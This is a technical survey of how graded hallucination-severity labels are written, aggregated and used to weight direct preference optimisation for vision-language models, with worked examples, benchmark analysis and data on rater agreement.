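# Graded hallucination severity labels as training signals in preference optimisation

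## What severity labels add to preference training

A hallucination is a statement in a model's response that is false or that the image, source text or evidence does not support. Hallucinations are common in models that describe images. For image captions, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that contradict the image from objects whose presence cannot be verified from it. Developers often try to reduce hallucinations through preference training, in which they take a better and a worse response to the same prompt and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. A severity label, or grade, adds to this comparison a number or an ordered category for how serious a hallucination is, and some training methods use the grade to change the size of the adjustment.

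Most of the direct evidence on severity labels comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a dog beside a green bicycle on an empty beach and write, "A dog sits beside a red bicycle on the beach while a man looks out to sea." The model has got the bicycle's colour wrong and invented the man. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the open models of the time tended to invent people. An editor corrects both errors, and the two descriptions form a preference pair. Training should make the corrected description (the chosen response) more likely and the original (the rejected response) less likely.

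A preference pair contains two texts and their order, but it does not record how serious an error is. Suppose a model gets a colour wrong when describing one photograph and invents a man when describing another. Most readers would think the invented man the worse mistake, but the two resulting pairs would have the same form and enter training with the same weight.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this complaint with a similar contrast in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. They argued that in certain scenarios developers should give non-existent objects priority over wrong colours. A fixed ranking of error types won't work, because a wrong colour is trivial on a bicycle but serious on a traffic light, so each error has to be graded in context. The grader is usually a judge, meaning a model that researchers prompt or train to find or grade errors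 in another model's response, and the severity label is then that judge's opinion.

### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers in this field often call their labels fine-grained, a term that covers two properties. The first is the number of grades on the severity scale, which can range from two (error or none) to a continuous score. The second is the unit of annotation, meaning the stretch of text that receives a label. This may be a response, a sentence, a claim or a single token (a word or piece of a word). Labels can be fine in one respect and coarse in the other.

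*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied only two grades, corrected and unchanged, to short segments of each response. Human annotators rewrote the faulty segments in responses to about 1,400 prompts. Responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Training weighted the tokens in corrected segments more heavily than the unchanged ones by a constant factor. The labels therefore marked the errors' locations but not their severity, so a wrong colour counted as much per token as an invented person.

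A severity scale with several levels does not help to separate two errors that share one label. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) uses a three-level scale, but one worked example in its prompt for judges gives a single grade to a whole response. The response mentions a child with a red umbrella and a dog nearby. The annotation lists both the dog and the colour as errors, and the grade is "major", so a reader cannot tell whether the colour error contributed to it.

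If fine-grained feedback beats coarse feedback, the gain may come entirely from labelling smaller units of text, because a label that points to the faulty sentence makes a good correction easier to write. An experiment that tests whether severity itself helps has to keep the unit fixed and vary only the grades.

### How direct preference optimisation uses a pair

Nearly all the methods discussed here modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace a two-stage procedure. Developers had first trained a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO optimises for the same objective using only the preference pairs.

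Let $x$ be the prompt (including any image), $y$ a response and $r(x,y)$ the reward, a number for how good the response is. The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

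Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

The second ingredient is the goal of training. The model $\pi$ should earn a high average reward, but it should pay for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

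The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises them for responses with high reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list every possible response, and even an estimate of this sum is expensive, so the formula looks useless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

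$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is the log of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The troublesome second term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the second term is the same for both and cancels.

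What remains is the preference gap $\Delta$, the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the gap and the DPO loss are

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big]$$

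The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ scales the step. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so for every pair $\Delta$ is zero, the factor is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The pair with the wrong colour and the pair with the invented man therefore start with the same factor. The factors can differ once training changes $\Delta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.27 for a pair whose $\Delta$ has grown to 10, and 0.73 for one whose $\Delta$ has moved the wrong way, to −10. Rafailov and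 colleagues found that the model could degenerate if they left this factor out.

Standard DPO weights pairs unequally, but not by severity. Xiao and colleagues write that it treats all pairs equally, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) likewise describes its training weight as fixed. That is true of the loss, which contains no outside weight, but the gradient gives more weight to pairs whose responses the model does not yet separate well. This weight need not match harm, since a grave error soon loses weight if the model unlearns it quickly, while a trivial error that is slow to unlearn keeps its weight. Length also has some influence, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and an invented man usually takes up more of them than a wrong colour. But length is a poor proxy for severity, as the traffic light example shows.

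The Bradley–Terry model can represent magnitude, because a larger difference in reward means a more lopsided preference. If a hundred people compared the same two responses, the split of their votes would reveal how much better one was. Preference data on hallucinations rarely work this way, since each pair gets only one verdict. More votes would not help where the chosen response is simply the rejected one with its errors removed. Any sensible labeller would prefer the corrected response, whether the error concerned a colour or a person, so the votes would be unanimous and would not show how severe the error was.

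In the loss, $\beta$ determines how large the gap $\Delta$ between two responses must become before the pair has little further effect on training. For $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ to reach 0.9, the gap must be about 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a high $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to its reference. Because the same $\beta$ applies to every pair, it cannot convey differences in severity, and a method that uses severity grades has to change the formula.

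### The benchmarks

The experiments on severity use a handful of common tests, all of which count hallucinations without grading them. The oldest is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues defined in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has two versions. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. Captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. Later work keeps the name CHAIRs but counts whole responses of several sentences instead of single sentences.

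Object HalBench applies both rates to detailed descriptions of photographs from COCO, a large public collection with labels for the objects in each picture. It counts only objects in the 80 COCO categories, as *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) notes. In Yu and colleagues' version, ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description, and CHAIRs excludes responses that mention no COCO object.

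The benchmark has 300 images, which Yu and colleagues drew at random. They describe a pool of eight prompts but don't specify whether each image is paired with one prompt or all eight. The scores reported by Alqahtani and colleagues suggest one. Their five CHAIRs values (53.00, 37.67, 38.00, 36.00 and 40.33 per cent) equal 159, 113, 114, 108 and 121 responses out of 300. With eight prompts per image there would be 2,400 responses, and all five counts would have to be divisible by eight, which is unlikely to happen by chance. With 300 responses, a difference of two percentage points amounts to six responses.

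CHAIR rates also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". CHAIRs rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent, while the average caption grew by about two fifths. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that both the original CHAIR test and Object HalBench are noisy, and recommends reporting recall alongside them, since a model can avoid hallucinations by writing very little.

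AMBER, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has such a measure built in. It consists of 1,004 images with human annotations for 337 kinds of object, and its generative part has a single prompt, "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from the response, keeps those that occur in the annotation vocabulary, and compares them with the objects really present. Four scores follow, each an average over all images:

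- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image.
- Hal is the share of responses with at least one absent object.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of likely inventions, which annotators drew up for each image.
- Cover is the share of the objects really in the image that the response mentions. This is coverage, and it is the only one of the four for which higher is better.

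Suppose the annotators of the beach photograph listed a dog, a bicycle, a beach, the sea and the sky, and the model's description mentions four of these plus a man. Its CHAIR is 20 per cent, its Cover is 80 per cent, and it counts as a hallucinated response under Hal. If "man" is on the list of likely inventions, Cog is 20 per cent too. Correcting the colour of the bicycle changes none of these scores. Deleting the clause about the man reduces CHAIR, Hal and Cog to zero, but it also removes the mention of the sea, so Cover falls to 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they cut real responses to various lengths, as hallucination and coverage both rose with length.

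AMBER's generative scores do not penalise a wrong colour, and they penalise every invented object equally. A training method that concentrated on objects and ignored colours would therefore lose nothing on these scores, whether or not its severity grades were sensible. AMBER covers attributes and relations only in a separate set of 14,216 yes-or-no questions.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun et al., 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, which has 96 images with one question each. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a human answer and some object labels, and these comparisons produce an overall score and a hallucination rate. Yu and colleagues had people find the hallucinations instead, because the annotations were too incomplete for them to trust GPT-4 with the task.

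POPE, from the same paper by Li and colleagues, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and requires no description. Half of the questions concern objects that are not in the image. The random setting draws these absent objects at random, the popular setting uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses objects that often appear alongside those in the image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports 500 images per dataset and six questions per image in each setting, or 27,000 questions over three datasets. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (how many "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). Because the answers are a single word, POPE measures recognition, and a model's descriptions can become more careful without any change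 in F1.

| Benchmark | Size | Main scores | Standard error of a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 300 images | CHAIRs, CHAIRi | 2.8 points, for CHAIRs of 40% |
| AMBER, generative part | 1,004 images | CHAIR, Hal, Cog, Cover | 1.4 points, for Hal of 25% |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 questions | GPT-4 score, hallucination rate | 5.1 points, for a rate of 50% |
| POPE, adversarial setting | 3,000 questions per dataset | F1 | 0.7 points, for accuracy of 85% |

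The last column, calculated as if the items were independent, shows roughly how far a single model's score might move on a fresh sample of the same size. Two models that describe the same images tend to make errors on the same ones, so the difference between their scores can vary somewhat less than these figures imply. Even so, a gap of a few points on MMHal-Bench is little evidence that one model is better.

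### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Zhao, Wang and colleagues proposed hallucination-aware DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had a vision-language model describe 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed human annotations, and gave GPT-4 each description and the annotations so that it could find and correct the errors. GPT-4 then rewrote both the original and corrected descriptions in one style. Without this last step, training picked up the difference in style between the two models, and the trained model ended up repeating the same words. The loss was the DPO loss above with the image as part of the prompt, plus an ordinary language-modelling term for stability. The method raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE from 51.13 per cent, which is close to chance, to 86.13 per cent. Although GPT-4 had examined every error in the descriptions, the pairs did not record how severe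 each one was. A year later Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4V also grade the severity of each faulty sentence, and used the grades in the loss. They called this method hallucination severity-aware DPO, or HSA-DPO.

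## How severity scales are written and applied

To grade hallucinations, developers need faulty responses, a written scale and a judge to apply it. If the training loss takes one number per response, they also need a rule for combining sentence grades. HSA-DPO and two later methods, HD-DPO and OPA-DPO, all begin by grading sentences, but their criteria for severity differ considerably.

### HSA-DPO

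Xiao and colleagues collected responses to two kinds of task in which vision-language models often make mistakes. The model wrote detailed descriptions of images from Visual Genome and answered questions that required some reasoning about an image.

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as the judge for the reasoning questions. To judge the descriptions, they gave GPT-4 a text version of Visual Genome's annotations, which list the objects in each image and their positions, attributes and spatial relations. They expected the annotations to produce more accurate labels than the image alone would. But annotations are rarely complete, so the judge can mistake a real object that the annotators left out for a hallucination. Yu and colleagues had distrusted GPT-4's verdicts on MMHal-Bench for the same reason.

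For each faulty sentence the judge records the type of hallucination (object, attribute or relationship), a reason for calling it one, a severity grade and a reason for the grade. The scale has three grades:

- Minor (1 point): the error concerns a small detail and does little to the overall portrayal of the scene.
- Moderate (2 points): a noticeable detail is wrong, but the scene as a whole remains understandable.
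- Major (3 points): a significant error or a wholly fabricated element fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding of the scene.

A sentence without hallucinations gets 0.

In the beach photograph, the wrong colour of the bicycle is presumably minor. The invented man is harder to place because he is wholly fabricated, yet a distant figure looking out to sea hardly changes the kind of scene, so one judge might call him major and another moderate. The scale also measures how far the description distorts the scene, not what could happen to someone who acts on it. If a model describes a red traffic light as green, a reader still understands that the picture shows a busy junction. A judge who applies the scale literally would therefore call the error moderate, even though a driver who relied on the description might be killed.

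The number of points assigned to each severity grade is a separate choice from the grade's definition. With values of 1, 2 and 3, three minor errors add up to one major error. The wording of the scale doesn't imply this equivalence, but it affects any total or average of the grades.

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label only a small dataset, then fine-tuned an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus-v1.2, on it as a detector that could produce the same labels more cheaply. The detector receives the prompt and a sentence, and it learns to write the type, the reason, the grade and the reason for the grade, in that order. Because the detector writes the grade before the reason for it, that reason cannot influence the grade, but it may still help a person check the labels. The ratio of clean to faulty training sentences affected the detector's performance considerably, and Xiao and colleagues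 settled on 1.2 to 1.

The detector then labels every sentence in new responses. Another open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, uses the detector's findings to rewrite each response without the hallucinations. The original and the rewritten version form the preference pair.

The grades used in training therefore come from an open model that imitates GPT-4's grades. The same model also determines what needs correcting, so its mistakes affect both the grade and the preference pair. If it misses an error, the sentence gets 0 and the error will probably remain in the chosen response. If it flags a true statement as an error, the severity score goes up and the rewriting model may delete correct information.

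The reason for accepting this extra step is cost. Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 16,000 preference pairs:

| Source of labels | Cost of 16,000 pairs | Cost per pair | Time per response | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | $4,800 | 30 cents | 20 seconds or more | none |
| GPT-4V | $1,600 | 10 cents | 8 seconds | none |
| Detector and rewriting model | $600 | 3.75 cents | 5 seconds | 5.7 hours |

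The human figures don't quite fit together. Thirty cents for 20 seconds is 54 dollars an hour, so the annotators probably needed much longer. The detector is three seconds faster per response than GPT-4V but takes 5.7 hours to train, so it saves time only after about 6,800 responses, assuming each system handles one at a time. Anyone who can send many requests to GPT-4V in parallel would save no time. The saving in money is easier to believe, and it grows with the size of the dataset.

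### HD-DPO

In 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues proposed hallucination-differentiated DPO (HD-DPO) in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They considered the grades in HSA-DPO a rough classification and wanted a score built from several measurements.

Their procedure starts by selecting images. They add noise to each image $x$ and have the model describe both the original and the noisy version. Call the two descriptions $y$ and $\dot{y}$. The selection score is

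$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\dot{y}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} + \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(y,x) - \mathrm{CLIP}(\dot{y},x)}{\mathrm{CLIP}(y,x)}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. CLIP is CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches an image, and both descriptions are compared with the original image. If noise raises the perplexity from 5 to 6 and lowers the CLIPScore from 0.80 to 0.72, the proportional changes are 0.20 and 0.10, and the image scores 0.30. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a high score means the description relies on unstable visual cues, and that such images are the ones likely to provoke severe hallucinations. They kept 5,000 of 23,000 images. The severity scores therefore only have to separate errors within a set of images that the researchers had already chosen as likely to produce severe ones.

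GPT-4V then finds the errors in each description, explains them and corrects them with as few edits as possible. It labels each faulty sentence with one or more of six error types: object, attribute, position, action, number and miscellaneous (for example, misread lettering). In a manual check, detection and correction were 93.5 per cent accurate. Xu and colleagues compute the severity score themselves, as the product of two factors.

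For the first factor, they show the image and the faulty sentence to the model that wrote it, and ask whether the sentence contains a hallucination. If the answer is yes, the factor is 0.5. If it is no, they add GPT-4V's explanation and ask again, and the factor is 1.0 for a yes or 1.5 for a second no. In tests, values closer together did not emphasise severe errors enough, while values further apart made the model neglect mild ones. The spacing is therefore based on what worked in training, not on a judgement of how much worse one error is than another.

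The second factor is 1 if the sentence contains one type of error, plus 0.5 for each further type. Xu and colleagues count types because individual errors are hard to count when several concern the same object. If one of the types is "object", they multiply the result by 1.2 because they consider object errors the most fundamental. But they derived the 1.2 from how often object errors and other errors occur, which does not measure how harmful those errors are.

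For the beach photograph, the possible scores are:

| Error in the sentence | Model recognises it at once | Model recognises it after the explanation | Model denies it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Invented man | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The model's answers can triple the score, whereas inventing an object rather than getting a colour wrong raises it by only a fifth. A wrong colour scores 1.5 if the model's answers deny the error twice, while an invented man scores 0.6 if the first answer acknowledges the error. Only 6.1 per cent of faulty sentences contain more than one type of error, and for the rest the score depends mostly on the model's answers.

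An illustration by Xu and colleagues has the same oddity. A model describing a picture of a woman at a table with a cake gets her action wrong and misreads the writing on the cake. The model recognises the first error but not the second, so the wrong action ranks as milder, although most readers would probably care more about the action than the writing.

HD-DPO thus grades both how unaware the model is of an error and the error's consequence, and awareness usually counts for more. This is defensible as a training signal, because a model that can already spot its mistake may need only a small adjustment, while a mistake it still defends after seeing an explanation is likely to be hard to correct. But the score then depends on the model as well as the error, so the same false sentence about the same image can score 0.5 when one model writes it and 1.5 when another does. Some of the effect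 may also duplicate that of DPO's own gradient, which already gives more weight to pairs that the model is slow to separate.

The questioning also handles GPT-4V's false alarms badly. If GPT-4V flags a true sentence, a model that interprets the image correctly will deny the error both times, and the sentence will get 1.5, the highest value for awareness. The more accurately a model interprets images, the more reliably GPT-4V's mistakes get this value. A model that tends to answer yes to any question has the opposite problem, because nearly all its errors would get 0.5.

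### OPA-DPO

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat severity as a secondary issue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They mainly argue that a model learns little from DPO on a corrected response it would almost never have written. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), therefore first uses ordinary fine-tuning on corrected responses and reference answers to make such texts more likely, then applies DPO. In the DPO stage, the severity grades determine how much weight each sentence of a response receives.

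GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the model's response and the reference answer, with a warning that the reference answer may be incomplete or wrong. It first writes its own description of the image. Then, for each sentence of the response, it copies the text, gives a score, names the kind of error, lists any misidentified objects, writes a corrected version and explains its decision. The score comes before the explanation, as in HSA-DPO's detector. GPT-4V may also add missing information at the end if the question cannot be answered without it.

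Yang and colleagues give the full scale in their appendix, along with the weight that each score has in the loss:

| Score | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accurate and relevant, needs no change | 2.5 |
| 3 | Largely correct, needs a small change (for example, a wrong count or size) | 2.0 |
| 2 | Substantial problems (for example, a wrong object or a wrong relationship between objects) | 1.5 |
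| 1 | Completely wrong or irrelevant | 1.0 |

This scale measures how much repair a sentence needs. Based on its examples, the red bicycle would get 3 and the invented man 2. A traffic light described as the wrong colour would probably also get 3, even though the error could cause an accident, because correcting it means changing only one word.

A sentence can score below 4 without being false. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4V gives feedback on a description of a man playing a video game in a living room. One sentence mentions a potted plant that is really a vase of flowers, and gets 2. Another correctly mentions a vase but leaves out the flowers, and gets 3, so the omission lowers the score just as a wrong count would. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4V's feedback here also contains hallucinations.

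Yang and colleagues describe the OPA-DPO score as an indication of severity and say that they want to concentrate training on the erroneous parts and their corrections. Yet the weight equals 0.5 plus half the score, so it rises with accuracy. A token in a flawless sentence counts two and a half times as much as a token in a sentence that is completely wrong. The supplement to the conference version of *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) has the same four weights, so this is not a slip in an early draft. The formula would suit the stated aim if a higher score meant a worse error, so perhaps someone treated an accuracy scale as a severity scale. Unless the training code differs from the published table, OPA-DPO is not evidence that weighting worse errors more heavily helps.

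A second label in OPA-DPO does give more weight to some faulty sentences. GPT-4V marks each error as a failure to recognise something in the image or as a failure of language, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Image-recognition errors get a weight of 3, and everything else gets 1. These weights apply in a separate part of the loss, which compares the model's behaviour on the intact image and on a copy with some pixels masked. But the label records the source of an error, not its severity, so a wrong colour and an invented man get the same weight because both are failures of image recognition.

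Yang and colleagues trained on 4,800 examples and Xu and colleagues on 5,000. At the ten cents per pair that Xiao and colleagues reported for GPT-4V, labelling either set would cost about 500 dollars. OPA-DPO's labels probably cost more, since GPT-4V has to write so much for each sentence. Still, a project of this size gains little from training its own detector and can use the stronger judge's grades directly.

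### From sentence grades to one score

OPA-DPO keeps a separate weight for every sentence. HSA-DPO and HD-DPO need one number per response, and they calculate it differently. Xiao and colleagues take the mean over all $T$ sentences, where $h_j$ is the grade of sentence $j$ and clean sentences count as 0:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

Xu and colleagues leave the clean sentences out. They average over the $K$ faulty sentences and weight each sentence's score $w_j$ by its number of tokens $t_j$:

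$$s = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j\, w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j}$$

A five-sentence response might have one sentence with a major error, one with a minor error and three with none. On the HSA-DPO scale, their grades are 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean grade is 4/5 = 0.8 over all sentences and 4/2 = 2.0 over the two faulty ones. The choice of denominator therefore changes the score by a factor of 2.5, even when judges agree on every grade.

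Weighting sentences by token count also affects the response's score. Suppose that under HD-DPO a 20-token sentence scores 1.8, because it invents an object and the model denies the error twice, and a 10-token sentence scores 0.5 for a wrong colour that the model recognises at once. The response then scores (20 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.5)/30, or about 1.37. If the lengths are swapped, the same two errors give (10 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.5)/30, or about 0.93. A grave error therefore has less influence on the score when it is stated briefly, even though it is just as grave.

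Xiao and colleagues divide the summed severity scores by the number of sentences to guard against length bias. A plain sum would give long responses the highest scores because they contain more sentences that can go wrong. If training then pushed hardest against long responses, the model could reduce its hallucinations just by writing less. Xiao and colleagues also argue that grading each sentence and averaging the scores is easier than judging the severity of a whole response.

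The mean over all sentences removes this bias, but it dilutes grave errors. A ten-sentence response with a single major error scores 0.3. A five-sentence response with two minor errors scores 0.4 and so counts as the more severe of the two. In a table of simple cases, the sum and the highest grade can stand for two obvious alternatives:

| Response | Mean over all sentences | Mean over faulty sentences | Sum | Highest grade |
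|---|---|---|---|---|
| One major error, one minor error, three clean sentences | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| The same response with five more clean sentences | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| The same five sentences with the minor error corrected | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four minor errors, one clean sentence | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |

Adding five harmless sentences halves the mean severity over all sentences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model might exploit this by padding its answers. The pairs in HSA-DPO are fixed before training, so the model cannot lower its scores by padding. But long responses with one grave error still enter training with low scores, and the method looks for errors in detailed descriptions, which tend to be long. The mean over all sentences is also the same for the first and last responses in the table, although the last contains four minor errors and no serious ones.

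The mean over faulty sentences avoids dilution but has a worse defect. Correcting the minor error raises the severity score from 2.0 to 3.0, because only the major error is left in the average. Likewise, adding a minor error to a response with one major error lowers its score. HD-DPO's token-weighted version has the same defect. Using the highest grade avoids both problems, but it gives one major error and five major errors the same score.

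The way a response divides its errors between sentences also affects its score. The description of the beach photograph has both errors in a single sentence, which gets one grade. If the judge calls the invented man major, the response scores 3.0 on HSA-DPO's scale. If the model describes the man in a separate sentence, the grades become 1 and 3, and the score falls to 2.0 under either denominator. HD-DPO is even more sensitive to this split. If the model denies every error, the single sentence scores 2.7. As two sentences, the description scores 1.5 for the colour and 1.8 for the man, so their token-weighted average cannot exceed 1.8.

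Keeping the grades separate, as OPA-DPO does, avoids all these effects, but the clean sentences can then carry most of the weight. Suppose GPT-4V gives the five sentences of the first response scores of 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4. If the sentences are equally long, the three clean ones carry 71 per cent of the total weight and the one with the major error carries less than 10 per cent. This happens because OPA-DPO, oddly, gives the worst sentences the least weight. A mapping that gave them the most weight would have the opposite result.

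HSA-DPO and HD-DPO both use the response's score as a multiplier in the loss, so it matters a good deal whether the score is above or below 1. When the score is the mean over all sentences, a response reaches 1 only if its errors add up to the equivalent of at least one minor error per sentence. The example with a major error scores 0.8. If Xiao and colleagues had averaged over faulty sentences only, every faulty response would score at least 1, because the lowest grade for an error is 1.

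Anyone who trains on the released HSA-DPO data should therefore check which denominator produced its scores. The published formula divides by the total number of sentences, but the released scores may not follow it. A program that stored only the flagged sentences and averaged their grades would accidentally divide by the number of faulty sentences instead. If nobody has rescaled the scores, a faulty response that scores between 0 and 1 rules out the mean over faulty sentences. If thousands of long responses include no such score, the program almost certainly left out the clean sentences.

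## How reliable severity grades are

Any method of combining sentence grades depends on the judge grading the sentences correctly. Raters mostly agree on whether a statement is a hallucination. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people labelled the responses of 17 models using verified answers. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was at least 0.94 for every model. A model judge can agree with human raters nearly as well as they agree with each other. In *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark for vision-language models, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.79 to 0.83 for three kinds of hallucination, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.82 to 0.86. Agreement on how serious a hallucination is appears to be much weaker.

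### Agreement between raters

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and graded the answers for severity from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong middle name 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, and an answer built around a wrong central claim 3. A largely invented answer, such as a confident account of a court case that never took place, gets 4. Two model judges graded each answer, and neither was the model that had written it. If their grades were within one point of each other, Wang took the average. Otherwise a third judge graded the answer and Wang took the median. Three human experts also graded 519 of the answers without seeing the judges' grades.

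Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers. The underlying model splits the grade that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ into four parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how much worse or better answer $i$ is than average, $\beta_j$ is how strict rater $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If the last three parts have variances $\sigma^2_\alpha$, $\sigma^2_\beta$ and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$, the ICC for the average of $k$ raters is

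$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + (\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/k}$$

An ICC of 1 means that all raters give identical grades, and an ICC of 0 means that the grades contain no information about the answers. Wang's results were:

| Raters | ICC of one rater | ICC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 0.374 | 0.545 (two judges) |
| Human experts | 0.66 | 0.85 (three experts) |

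Only 37 per cent of the variation in a single judge's grades therefore comes from differences between the answers. Averaging two judges' grades halves the remaining 63 per cent, which gives a reliability of 0.374/(0.374 + 0.313), or about 0.54, as in the table. By the same formula, it would take four judges to match the reliability of one expert and ten to match that of all three experts.

The experts' sample made a high ICC easier to reach, though. Wang chose the 519 answers to cover five severity bands, so grave errors were much more common among them than in ordinary output, whereas the judges' figures come from 60,568 answers that were not selected this way. Larger real differences between answers raise the ICC even if the raters are no more careful. If strictness and inconsistency together have a variance of 0.5, for example, the ICC is 0.67 when the variance in the answers' severity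 is 1.0, but 0.375 when it is 0.3. This effect alone could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.66 and 0.374.

Wang also reports that each expert's grades on the 519 answers had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the judges' grades, which suggests that the effect was large. If the judges' reliability had been 0.545 on these answers and each expert's 0.66, the correlation could hardly have exceeded √(0.545 × 0.66), or 0.60, so the judges must have been more reliable on this sample than on the full set. It remains unclear how much less reliable they are than people grading the same answers.

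### Grades that are too high

Judges also make errors in a consistent direction, grading answers too high. Wang had one expert check 340 answers that the judges had graded 2.0, 20 from each of 17 models. The expert agreed with 163 of the grades (47.9 per cent) and found 63 debatable (18.5 per cent). The expert thought the other 114 answers (33.5 per cent) deserved 0 or 0.5, at least 1.5 points below the judges' grade. In the study of 519 answers, the corresponding rate for human raters was 13.7 per cent.

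Many of the over-graded answers were correct. Some contained caveats that the judge mistook for uncertainty, some used a synonym ("emperor" where the reference answer had "king"), some left out a minor qualification, and some rounded a number differently. Training on grades like these would teach a model to avoid careful qualifications.

The over-grading rate ranged from 15 to 55 per cent across models, but with only 20 answers per model, chance alone would produce roughly that spread. So there is little evidence that the judges graded some models more harshly than others.

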